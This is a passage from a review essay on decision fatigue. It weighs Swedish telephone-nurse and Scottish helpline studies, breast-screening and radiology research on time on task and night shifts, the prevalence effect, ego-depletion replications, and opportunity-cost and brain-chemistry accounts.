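Their first objection was that the original plan contained predictions that could not all be true: tired nurses would move towards their own usual rating and also towards both ends of the scale. It also included reasons why calls should get shorter and reasons why they should get longer. Andersson and colleagues replaced the prediction about extremes with the one about higher urgency, and stopped treating call length and consultations as tests of decision fatigue. This shows why registered reports are useful, since the original plan would have let the researchers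 claim support from almost any result.

Allan also pointed out that some of the supposedly fresh afternoon nurses might be hours into their shift, since a nurse who started at 1pm could still count as fresh just before 5pm. The reply was that this was rare. The afternoon nurses had been at work for an average of 0.6 hours, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so few of them can have been hours into a shift. This answers the objection for total working time but not for time since a break, because a morning nurse may have just come back from lunch.

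The referees also worried about mistaking paperwork for breaks. The original plan was to count gaps of up to 60 minutes as breaks, but the limit was lowered to 40 when Allan and Maier noted that the longest standard break was only 30. The lower limit stayed at 8 minutes, although the shortest standard break is 15. Counting paperwork as a break would make the calls before and after breaks more alike, and so push the result towards no effect. The Scottish study has a similar weakness, because it counted every gap of 15 minutes or more as a break, even if the nurse was at her desk waiting for a call.

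Allan's last substantial objection was about a pattern that looks like fatigue. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating more often as a shift went on, and Allan asked why Andersson and colleagues dismissed this when nurses started work at such varied times. They answered that most shifts start within two or three short periods, so nurses late in a shift are usually working at a late hour, when different kinds of patient call. Their supplement shows that the mix of complaints does change over the day. Their answer is also convincing because the rise appeared in afternoon and night shifts but not in morning ones, and fatigue should affect all three.

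In her final report, Allan called the study elegantly designed and accepted that the data justified its conclusions. She asked the authors to acknowledge in the abstract that weaker effects, or effects in particular settings, were still possible, and they changed it.

### Explaining the disagreement

Sample size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the relevant samples are almost the same size. The Scottish result rests on 3,948 calls, and the Swedish test of urgency around breaks on 3,794. The larger Swedish test, which uses overlapping shifts, compares nurses by how long they have been at work and found no effect. Allan and colleagues found no effect of time at work either, so the Swedish test supports their result on total workload and does not contradict their result on breaks.

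The break test is the only one that conflicts directly with the Scottish finding, and it may have compared similar levels of fatigue. A typical Swedish nurse takes 21 calls in a shift, with lunch and one or two shorter breaks, so each stretch of work is roughly five to seven calls. The test compared the last five calls before a break with the first five after it. In a stretch of seven, those are calls three to seven and calls one to five, so the "tired" calls are on average only two calls further from a break than the "rested" ones. In a stretch of exactly five, the two sets cover the same positions, and the test could not detect any effect. At the Scottish rate of 5.5% per call, a gap of two calls would raise the odds by about 11%, a d of roughly 0.06. The upper limit of the Swedish interval is 0.02, so the result still counts against an effect of the Scottish size, but not by a wide margin.

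Flexibility in the analysis may have contributed to the Scottish result. Allan and colleagues planned four tests and corrected for running four, and the effect of time since a break was highly significant (p < 0.001). But their data had been collected for another purpose, so they had to choose what counted as a break and what counted as a conservative decision. They don't mention registering those choices in advance. Andersson and colleagues had far less freedom in their analysis once the journal had accepted their plan.

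The default option also differed. In Scotland, same-day referral was both the cautious choice and the usual one, so a tired nurse would choose it whether out of habit or caution. Swedish nurses gave the lowest rating, "wait", to 32.1% of the calls they rated and the highest to 16.1%. For many types of call, habit would lead to a low rating and caution to a high one, so the two effects could partly cancel out in the average. That might hide an effect of fatigue on the urgency ratings, but the separate test of usual ratings should have detected the reliance on habit.

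Decision-support software is a weaker explanation, because nurses in both countries used it. In Scotland it suggested further questions and conditions to consider, and the nurse made the final decision. The Swedish system works from the caller's symptoms, but the Swedish study had no data on how closely nurses followed it. If they followed it closely, fatigue had less room to affect their decisions.

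The Swedish nurses may also have had more chances to recover. Their calls averaged 7.6 minutes, about half as long as the Scottish ones, and they had almost five minutes between calls. Allan and colleagues cite evidence that breaks of only three minutes can offset a decline in productivity. But the Swedish nurses spent part of each gap writing up the last case, and nobody has tested whether such gaps help nurses recover.

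Queueing in Scotland and the small contrast in the Swedish break test seem the most likely of these explanations to matter, because each could produce much of the disagreement even if the nurses themselves did not differ.

### What the null result rules out

The Swedish study makes it very unlikely that six hours of this work greatly changes how urgently nurses rate calls, because the upper limit of the interval is about 0.15 points on the rating scale. Differences between nurses are much easier to see. A nurse at the 25th percentile gave the highest rating to 11.5% of calls, while a nurse at the 75th percentile gave it to 19.5%.

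It does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one in jobs with longer cases, fewer pauses or no software. It also does not rule out a loss of accuracy. If tired nurses rated some calls too high and about as many too low, the average would stay the same, and the share of usual ratings might too. Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on an organisation's policy without evidence from that organisation. That is reasonable for rules about referrals. However, Allan noted in her review that boredom or low motivation would still be worth addressing if they caused the changes seen elsewhere.

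Allan and colleagues suggested experiments with breaks of different lengths. If a helpline assigned break times at random, how busy the evening was could no longer affect which nurses had rested. Researchers could then also follow up callers to find out who had needed urgent care, which neither study did.

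## Do specialists miss more disease late in a session?

Specialists who read breast-screening images miss few, if any, extra cancers late in a session. They also recall fewer healthy women for further tests, so a larger share of their decisions is correct. In most laboratory studies, radiologists are worse at finding disease after a long working day or a night shift, but those studies measure the effects of long hours and lost sleep rather than the effect of making many decisions.

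Image reading is a better test of decision fatigue than parole or telephone advice because later findings can show whether a decision was correct. In breast screening, a specialist examines a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and either recalls her for more tests or returns her to routine screening. A biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry should record any cancer that causes symptoms in the next few years in a woman who wasn't recalled. Researchers can therefore estimate a hit rate and a false alarm rate, although imperfectly, since some of the later cancers could not have been seen at screening. Endoscopy has only part of this advantage because a laboratory examines the tissue a doctor removes but not the growths the doctor overlooks.

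Radiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", but it is not the sensitivity that d′ measures.

### Reversing the second reader's order

In England, two readers examine each batch of mammograms, usually in the same order. If attention fades over a batch, both readers will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. In a randomised trial called CO-OPS, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested whether reversing the second reader's order would help (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016).

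The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned it to one of two equal groups, which both readers read either in the same order or in opposite orders. Some of the same-order batches ran backwards for both readers, so a reader working backwards could not tell which group the batch was in. The median batch contained 35 women.

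| | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes. The same was true for younger women, whose cancers are harder to see, and for the first and last five cases of a batch, where any benefit should have been largest. At 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it.

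The trial is good evidence that reversing the order is not worth the trouble. It is much weaker evidence that readers don't tire, because even a large decline would have produced only a small benefit. Suppose that each reader finds 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, and that the clinic detects a cancer if either reader notices it:

Both miss, same order = (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20) / 2 = 2.5%

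Both miss, opposite order = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0%

Reversing the order would catch one more cancer in every 200. With about ten cancers per 1,000 women, that is one extra cancer per 20,000 women screened, whereas Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect one extra per 2,000. On these assumptions, a reader's hit rate would have to fall from 90% to below 60% within half an hour for the reversal to catch one extra per 2,000. The benefit could be greater if tiredness affected the detection of only certain kinds of cancer, but the trial could still have missed a substantial decline in hit rate.

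In a more direct but exploratory test, the researchers followed each first reader's decisions through the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). At the lower end of that interval, a hit rate of 80% would fall to about 74%.

Readers recalled 6.4% of the women they saw first and 4.6% of those they saw 40th. They kept finding about as many cancers, so the drop in recalls was mostly among healthy women.

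### Hit rate, false alarms and criterion

A batch of 35 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers go through several batches without stopping. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied these longer sessions in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), using the trial's records. They counted a reader's position from the last gap of at least 20 minutes and followed sessions up to the 200th woman. They also included cancers that caused symptoms within three years of screening, which the 2016 analysis could not include.

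By the end of a long session, readers were faster and recalled fewer women:

| Position since last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The fall in the recall rate corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.2, close to the change in referrals by Scottish telephone nurses between breaks. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would be 28,400 recalls a year.

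Differences between early and late cases cannot easily explain the decline in recall, because in half the trial the two readers saw the same women's cases in opposite orders, and recall fell over the batch in both orders. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it was not caused by fast readers with low recall rates working longer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that cancer detection did not change with time on task. Their estimate is less reassuring than that sounds. For every five further women, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that becomes:

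Odds ratio = 0.998^40 ≈ 0.92

Confidence interval = 0.994^40 to 1.0008^40 ≈ 0.79 to 1.03

The best estimate is that readers found about 8% fewer cancers at the end of a very long session than at the start, but the data are compatible with both no fall and a fall of about a fifth.

A small fall is what we would expect if readers became stricter without losing any ability. At the start of a working day, the false alarm rate was 4.7% over the first 30 women, and it was 3.5% from the 91st woman onwards. Suppose the hit rate starts at 75%, an invented figure:

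| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 75% | 4.7% | 2.35 | 0.50 |
| Late: same hit rate | 75% | 3.5% | 2.49 | 0.57 |
| Late: stricter only | 70% | 3.5% | 2.35 | 0.64 |

If false alarms fall and the hit rate really stays the same, readers must be getting better at telling cancers from harmless features (a higher d′), whereas with an unchanged d′ they must miss a few more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no clear change in d′ and a rise in the criterion, meaning that readers needed stronger signs before recalling a woman. They favour this shift as the explanation, and suggest that it led readers to miss few extra cancers because English readers recall women on very slight signs, so the first cases they drop when they become stricter are the least suspicious.

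This drift towards the quicker option counts as decision fatigue under Maier and colleagues' definition, but not under Choudhury and Saravanan's, because the quality of the decisions did not clearly fall. A researcher who had only the recall rates could easily have reported that tired specialists were sending women home without proper checks.

#### What breaks do

Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session that followed at least eight hours away from reading. When breaks of 20 minutes or more also counted as starting a new session, the figure was about 4.7%. In both cases, the recall rate fell again as the session went on.

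Rested readers raised more false alarms, so fatigue may not explain the change, even though a change that reverses after a rest would normally suggest it. Almost half of the fall in recall also came within the first 40 women, when readers should have been least tired. They may have needed to see some ordinary cases to remind them what a healthy breast looks like. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had earlier reported a similar pattern in seven readers at one English centre, who recalled more women among the first ten cases after a break than among the next ten.

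Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work through up to 200 women's cases without a break if they wish. Readers in the study chose when to stop, so those who reached the 200th case may have been the ones who still felt alert. The results therefore don't support making everyone read for two hours, and the possibility of missed cancers is a reason for caution even when readers choose to continue. The results do count against imposing frequent breaks on all readers, such as the break every 10 to 15 minutes that British rules for cervical screening have required.

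### The Norwegian records

Norwegian radiologists also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, but missed slightly more cancers. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. The study counted a 15-minute gap as a break and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and the radiologist.

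| Position since last break | False alarms | Cancers found, per 1,000 readings | Cancers missed, per 1,000 readings | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5.4% | 4.0 | 0.60 | 88.6% |
| 60th | 4.9% | 3.9 | 0.62 | 87.7% |
| 150th | 4.3% | 3.7 | 0.66 | 85.9% |
| 200th | 3.9% | 3.6 | 0.69 | 84.8% |

In the Norwegian study, the number of cancers found fell by 10% between the 10th and 200th positions, close to the 8% fall estimated in the English study. The two studies are often contrasted because only the Norwegian fall was statistically significant.

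Much of the Norwegian fall seems to reflect fewer cancers in the late positions rather than more misses. Found and missed cancers together drop from 4.6 to about 4.3 per 1,000 readings. One reason may be that some radiologists heard about suspicious cases from colleagues and read them first. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, and 47.7 per 1,000 when they opened a single woman's images and then stopped. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their models, but later positions could still have fewer obvious cancers. If the remaining cancers are harder to see, the hit rate will fall even if the radiologist is reading as well as before.

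The hit rates are also too high at every position. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist noticed it, and they did not include cancers that caused symptoms between screenings. A cancer that two tired radiologists both overlooked was therefore not counted.

At face value, the figures imply that about 8,000 readings at the 150th position would include one more missed cancer and roughly 90 fewer false alarms than the same number at the 10th. A false alarm here means that a radiologist asked colleagues to discuss the images, and many of those women were never recalled. Most people would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, but they would disagree about how many. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70. This compromise rests on judgement as much as on the data, because the hit rate declines gradually.

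More demanding images may call for shorter sessions. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* studied readers learning to interpret a quick form of breast MRI, which produces more images per scan than a mammogram. It found a trend towards fewer false alarms and more missed cancers in larger batches, and agreement with the true outcome tended to worsen after 50 scans. This was a training exercise, so the readers did not face the consequences of missing a real patient's cancer.

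### Long days and night shifts

The claim that radiologists suffer from decision fatigue often draws on research into long working hours. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, for example, attributes poor judgement late in the day to continuous decision-making, and discusses it alongside long shifts and sleep deprivation. These causes need different remedies. Giving radiologists other work in the afternoon would reduce the number of decisions they make, but it would not help someone who had been awake all night.

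Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists and trainees before and after a day of clinical reading. Each examined 60 sets of bone images, half of which contained a fracture. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen set with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen set without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like d′, AUC does not depend on how readily a reader reports a fracture.

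The readers' AUC for detecting fractures fell from 0.885 in the morning to 0.852 after work. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this means d′ fell from about 1.70 to 1.48. The readers had become worse at telling fractures from normal bone, whereas those in breast screening had adopted a stricter criterion.

Readers also had more difficulty focusing their eyes after work. A day of reading involves many decisions, thousands of glances at a screen and about eight more hours awake, and comparing morning with evening cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the decisions, researchers would need to compare readers who had worked equally long but decided different numbers of cases.

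Experience may protect some radiologists. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), 22 radiologists and 22 trainees looked for small lumps in lung scans, and overall accuracy was again lower after work. But *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that only the trainees' accuracy fell, from 79% to 75%. It also describes a study of scans from people with multiple injuries, in which the AUC for major fractures was 0.945 for radiologists who had worked for eight hours and 0.944 for rested ones. That evidence is weaker because the study compared different radiologists, but it shows no decline.

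#### After a night shift

Night work seems to do more harm. Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tested 12 radiologists and trainees once during normal day work and once after a night shift. In each session they examined 20 bone images, 15 with a fracture, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their average AUC was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after the night shift.

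The researchers also published the total numbers of correct and incorrect answers, from which we can calculate d′ and the criterion:

| | Fractures found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 124 of 180 (69%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| After a night shift | 108 of 180 (60%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 1.44 | 0.47 |

The readers' threshold for reporting a fracture hardly changed after a night shift. They missed more fractures and also reported more that were not there, so becoming stricter cannot explain the result. They also took longer, 35.9 seconds per image compared with 24.8, whereas breast screening readers sped up over a session. The fracture figures combine 12 people of varying ability and include only 11 false alarms in total, so the exact values are uncertain.

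This loss points to sleepiness and the body clock rather than accumulated decisions. The "not fatigued" session took place at 4pm, near the end of a nine-hour day, so the radiologists had done about a full shift's work before both sessions, but only one of those shifts ran through the night. The study probably underestimates how much a night shift lowers accuracy compared with the start of a normal day.

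#### Errors in daily practice

Hanna also led a much larger study of mistakes in routine work, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*. It covered 2,922,377 examinations at a company whose radiologists work remotely. Reviewers found 4,294 major errors, and the number peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Because these are counts rather than rates, the peak is a sign of fatigue only if radiologists were not also reading more examinations at that point.

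The study also linked errors to busy shifts. Radiologists read 119 examinations on average in shifts that contained a major error, compared with 68 in all shifts. This looks like strong evidence that heavy workloads cause mistakes, but a busy shift also offers more chances to make one. If every examination carried the same risk, a shift with 120 examinations would be about twice as likely to contain an error as a shift with 60. The average size of the shifts with errors would then depend only on the mean and standard deviation of all shifts, which were 67.6 and 60.2:

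Expected average = 67.6 + 60.2² / 67.6 ≈ 121

The researchers found almost exactly this, so the figures are what we would expect if radiologists made mistakes at the same rate however many examinations they read. *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* reports a similar gap among specialists in brain and spine imaging, with 46.6 examinations in shifts with an error and 34.1 in shifts without. The same calculation predicts about 44 for the shifts with an error, so extra opportunities for error account for most of that gap too.

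An error rate avoids this problem. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe research by Ruutiainen and colleagues on 8,062 examinations that ten trainees interpreted during shifts of more than ten hours. Senior doctors later made major corrections to about 2% of the reports from the last two hours and 1% of the earlier ones. The study covered only ten trainees, and hours awake and time of night could again explain the difference.

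Other records show no decline. Michel and Shields (2010) found no loss of accuracy towards the end of shifts at a company. Both worked for the company, which had an interest in the result. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports slightly less often at night than during the day. But the junior radiologists were also less busy at night, with about 20 reports an hour compared with 26, and their hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference in accuracy by time of day.

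In an analysis of English screening data that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton summarise, women whose mammograms were read in the evening were about 7% more likely to be recalled than others, with no clear difference in cancers detected. These results do not suggest that readers simply become stricter in the evening. Recall falls over a session but is slightly higher late in the day, and tiredness with a single fixed effect on readers' criterion for recall cannot easily explain both patterns.

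### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they are fully rested. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters in screening, where more than 99 in every 100 women have no cancer. It can look like fatigue because a reader who has just seen many healthy women in a row may come to expect another.

Part of the effect follows from signal detection theory. Suppose a rested person has a d′ of 2 and wants to give as many correct answers as possible. When half the images contain a target, the best criterion is 0, and the person misses 16% of the targets. When only one image in ten contains a target, the best criterion is:

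c = ln(0.90 / 0.10) / d′ = 2.20 / 2 ≈ 1.10

The person now misses 54% of the targets, although false alarms fall from 16% to about 2% and the share of correct answers rises from 84% to 93%. The person says no more often because that answer is more likely to be right when targets are rare, not because of tiredness or lost ability. In screening, a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, so readers should say yes far more readily than this calculation implies. The English trial shows that they do, since only about a fifth of the women recalled had cancer.

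The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed a fuller account, the multiple-decision model, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use to interpret their results. In this model, a reader does not make one judgement about the whole image:

1. The reader gets a quick overall impression and picks out an area to inspect.
2. The reader decides whether that area contains a cancer, using a criterion.
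3. If the answer is no, the reader moves on to another area.
4. The search ends when the reader finds a cancer or reaches a "quitting threshold", the point at which further looking no longer seems worthwhile.

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stays the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that time on task has the same two effects, which would explain why their readers became faster and stricter. In Norway, shorter reading times accounted for an estimated 17% of the association between a later position and fewer cancers found, so quitting early can explain only part of that association.

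The prevalence effect can appear at the first case of the morning, though, whereas fatigue should build up even if half the cases contain a target. In the laboratory studies of long days, half of the bone images in the 2010 study contained fractures, as did three-quarters of those in the night-shift study, so the readers had no reason to expect a normal image. The decline in those studies is therefore unlikely to be a prevalence effect.

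Fatigue and expectation are hard to tell apart in a screening session because the run of healthy women grows as the reader gets through more cases. A break does not settle the matter, because it could both rest the reader and weaken the expectation left by recent cases. Researchers could separate the two by adding images with known cancers to some sessions. If readers then kept their early recall rate to the end, expectation would be the likely cause of the usual fall in recalls. If their recall rate still fell, fatigue or growing familiarity with the task would be more likely.

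More rest might help a tired reader, but it would not help readers who miss cancers because they are rare. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that software could remove the clearly normal images, so that a larger share of the rest contained disease and readers missed less of it. They also warn that reading only difficult cases could be more tiring.

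## What could cause decisions to change over a session?

The best-known explanation is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, but large replications have found an effect close to zero. Decisions could still change late in a session for other reasons. Extra care may stop seeming worth the effort, hard mental work may alter brain chemistry, attention may fade during monotonous work, or people may learn a quicker way to decide. Selective stopping can also produce a trend even if the decider hasn't changed.

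### Ego depletion

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues introduced the theory in *Ego depletion* (1998). They proposed that all acts of self-control draw on the same resource, so one act weakens the next even if they are unrelated. In their first experiment, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. The fourth experiment comes closest to decision fatigue, because people became more passive after a task that demanded a lot of self-control.

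*The Strength Model of Self-Control* compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use, and describes blood glucose as an important part of the energy that self-control uses. If that were right, it would help explain why judges might become more lenient after a meal. However, *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that meta-analyses have cast doubt on the role of glucose.

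#### Does choosing use up self-control?

Ego depletion can cause decision fatigue only if choosing itself uses up the resource. *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues, 2008) tested this in several experiments. In the first, 30 students either made 292 choices, mostly between products such as T-shirts and scented candles, or rated how often they had used such products. The experimenter then offered them five cents for every ounce they drank of an unpleasant mixture containing vinegar. Those who had made choices drank 2.1 ounces on average, and the others drank 7.7. In a later experiment, students who had made choices kept an arm in icy water for 28 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for the others.

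Kathleen Vohs, who led the research, told Pacific Standard that even choosing between white and black socks is taxing (*Being a Decider Takes Its Toll*). If so, almost any job would be depleting.

The effects are suspiciously large for such small samples. The difference in the vinegar experiment is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 1.35. With 15 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if d is at least 0.75:

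Smallest significant d = 2.05 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.75

If journals mainly publish significant results, published experiments of this size will greatly exaggerate any small effect. Vohs and colleagues also cite an experiment by Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006) in which people who freely chose their favourite option showed no depletion.

A more basic problem is that drinking vinegar and enduring cold water are not decisions about cases. To find decision fatigue, the researchers would have had to compare the last of the 292 choices with the first. In one experiment, they gave students 15 minutes to practise for a maths test. Those who had just chosen their university courses practised for 8.4 minutes and the others for 11.4, but both groups solved about the same number of problems. In another experiment, choosing did reduce the quantity and quality of students' arithmetic. In a pilot study, people who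 made choices felt no more tired than people who rated the same products.

Choudhury and Saravanan cite research closer to decision fatigue, in which German car buyers accepted more default options after a complex series of choices about an Audi. But they may have done so because they had already chosen the features they cared about or had learned that comparing options was rarely worthwhile.

#### The replications

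The first large meta-analysis of ego depletion combined 198 comparisons and found an average d of 0.62. Carter and McCullough then checked the same data for publication bias. Chance affects the results of small studies more, so if only positive results are published, small studies will report larger effects than big ones. Carter and McCullough plotted effect size against margin of error and extended the line to a study with no error. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, this correction eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed it. Such corrections are uncertain, because small studies may also find larger effects by using stronger manipulations, so new experiments are better evidence.

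In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same procedure and found an effect size (d) of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Baumeister and Vohs objected that few earlier studies had used that procedure. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* accepted this objection, but doubted that the two would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. It also welcomed their plan to run their own multi-site test.

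The results appeared five years later. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion suggested the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work, so it is difficult to argue that the tasks were unsuitable. Each laboratory used one of two procedures:

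- In one, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them continued as before, while the others followed a harder rule that depended on whether a vowel came just before or after the "e". Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, some of them impossible, for as long as they were willing.
- In the other, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

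The overall effect was a d of 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14). The data were 4.4 times more likely under no effect than under an effect of around 0.30, the size the researchers had specified beforehand. This is fairly good evidence against an effect of that size, but not against one of 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers' rules excluded 30% of participants, far more than the researchers had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

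The details don't offer the theory much support either. Participants rated the hard version of the writing task as much more demanding than the easy version (d = 3.09), while the difference for the crossing-out task was smaller (d = 0.46). If the theory were right, the writing task should have depleted them more, but its effect on the next task was 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the crossing-out task. The estimation questions may be a poor measure of self-control. In the tracing task, people in the harder condition gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after roughly 16 minutes instead of 17.

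Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who said the first task had tired them. This result was exploratory, and participants rated their fatigue only after the second task, so some who gave up early may have blamed tiredness.

The most favourable of the three large replications is *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), in which 12 laboratories tested 1,775 people. Participants first did a Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and then a task in which they had to look away from a flash. The effect size was 0.10 and statistically significant, and it rose to 0.16 after excluding participants who might have been responding at random.

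An effect of 0.10 would hardly be noticeable in a courtroom. If judges started by granting 65% of parole requests, it would lower the rate to about 61%:

Odds ratio = e^(0.10 × π/√3) ≈ 1.20

Late odds = 1.857 / 1.20 ≈ 1.55

Late rate = 1.55 / 2.55 ≈ 61%

The parole rate in the newer Israeli data fell by about 30 percentage points.

#### The defenders' replies

Baumeister and Vohs (2016) revised the theory. They now claim that people conserve energy once they have used some of it, whereas the earlier version claimed that the brain runs out of fuel. Under the revised theory, people use energy more freely when a task is important or when they expect to recover soon. This explains why motivation can temporarily overcome depletion, which would be puzzling if the energy were gone.

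The revision also makes the theory harder to test. If tired people do worse, they are conserving energy, and if they do just as well, they may have thought the task worth the energy. But the theory still predicts that people who make a special effort while depleted will do worse afterwards than people who do not.

Supporters still defend the effect. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by Baumeister and colleagues, says that alternative explanations have largely failed and that the effect's replicability is now well established. It also argues that better studies use longer and more demanding tasks. That is reasonable, because five minutes of awkward writing is much shorter and less demanding than a day in court. But "well established" is much too strong, because two of the three large replications found no significant effect and the third found a very small one.

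Other recent research is further removed from decisions about cases. *How does ego depletion reduce sports performance in athletes?* (2025), for example, reviews experiments on athletes, including one in which people held a plank for less time after a task requiring self-control. Such results provide little evidence about whether a doctor prescribes correctly.

#### Why people could still tire

The replications tested whether several minutes of self-control make people worse at a different task straight afterwards, whereas decision fatigue concerns hours of the same kind of work. Participants in the harder conditions of the 2021 test were also only slightly more tired, rating their fatigue at 3.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.9 for the others, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when people are exhausted.

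Ego depletion is only one theory of why people tire. Radiologists detected fewer fractures after a night shift, and that result holds whether or not self-control uses up a resource. But the failed replications remove one of the main reasons to expect a few dozen ordinary decisions to change the next one. Researchers who find a decline in a court or clinic can no longer assume that ego depletion explains it.

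### Effort as a cost

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that a task feels effortful when something else seems more worthwhile, not because the person has run out of anything. A person can give full attention to very few tasks at once, so concentrating on one means giving up the benefits of another. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative. On this account, the feeling of effort encourages the person to switch tasks or try less hard.

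Suppose that checking a file for two more minutes has a 5% chance of revealing a mistake that would take an hour to fix. The check saves an average of three minutes of fixing, so it is worth making if the reviewer has nothing better to do. If a queue builds up and each minute of the reviewer's time becomes twice as valuable, the check uses the equivalent of four minutes and is no longer worthwhile. The reviewer will then rely more on first impressions or a default, although their ability has not changed.

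This account predicts that higher stakes should improve performance immediately, without any rest. A tempting alternative, such as a phone on the desk, should reduce effort even at the start of the day. Performance should decline more on harder cases if they take longer to check, unless they are also more important. A break should help only if it changes what the person wants to do next, for example by letting them eat or answer messages.

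Paying the loan officers in India by results almost removed their bias, which supports part of this. But that bias was the gambler's fallacy, and the officers were not necessarily tired. A related theory by Inzlicht and Schmeichel predicts that people become less motivated after exerting self-control, but participants in the 2021 test who had done the harder task were just as motivated as the rest. Several hours of work might still reduce motivation when a few minutes does not.

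The study of Swedish nurses is a closer test. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on the similar theory of rational inattention, and neither held. The theory could still be right if six hours of taking calls did not make listening much harder.

### Brain chemistry after a day of hard work

A long day of demanding mental work may physically affect the brain. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) had 40 people work at a computer for just over six hours. Twenty-four did hard versions of tasks that involved switching between rules and remembering recent letters, and 16 did easy versions. At intervals, participants also chose between rewards, such as a small sum soon or a larger sum later.

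Wiehler and colleagues used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the concentration of chemicals in a brain region. By the end of the day, glutamate levels in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in deliberate control, were higher in the group that had done hard tasks. Nerve cells use glutamate to send signals, but too much of it outside the cells can disrupt their activity. That group also shifted towards rewards that came sooner or required less effort. The researchers suggest that the need to regulate glutamate makes further mental control harder, so people choose easier options.

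This is better evidence of physical strain from long work than the glucose theory had. But the study was small, and its scans cannot show that glutamate caused the shift toward smaller, sooner rewards. Choosing such a reward is also not a mistake, so the study did not measure decision quality the way a count of missed cancers would.

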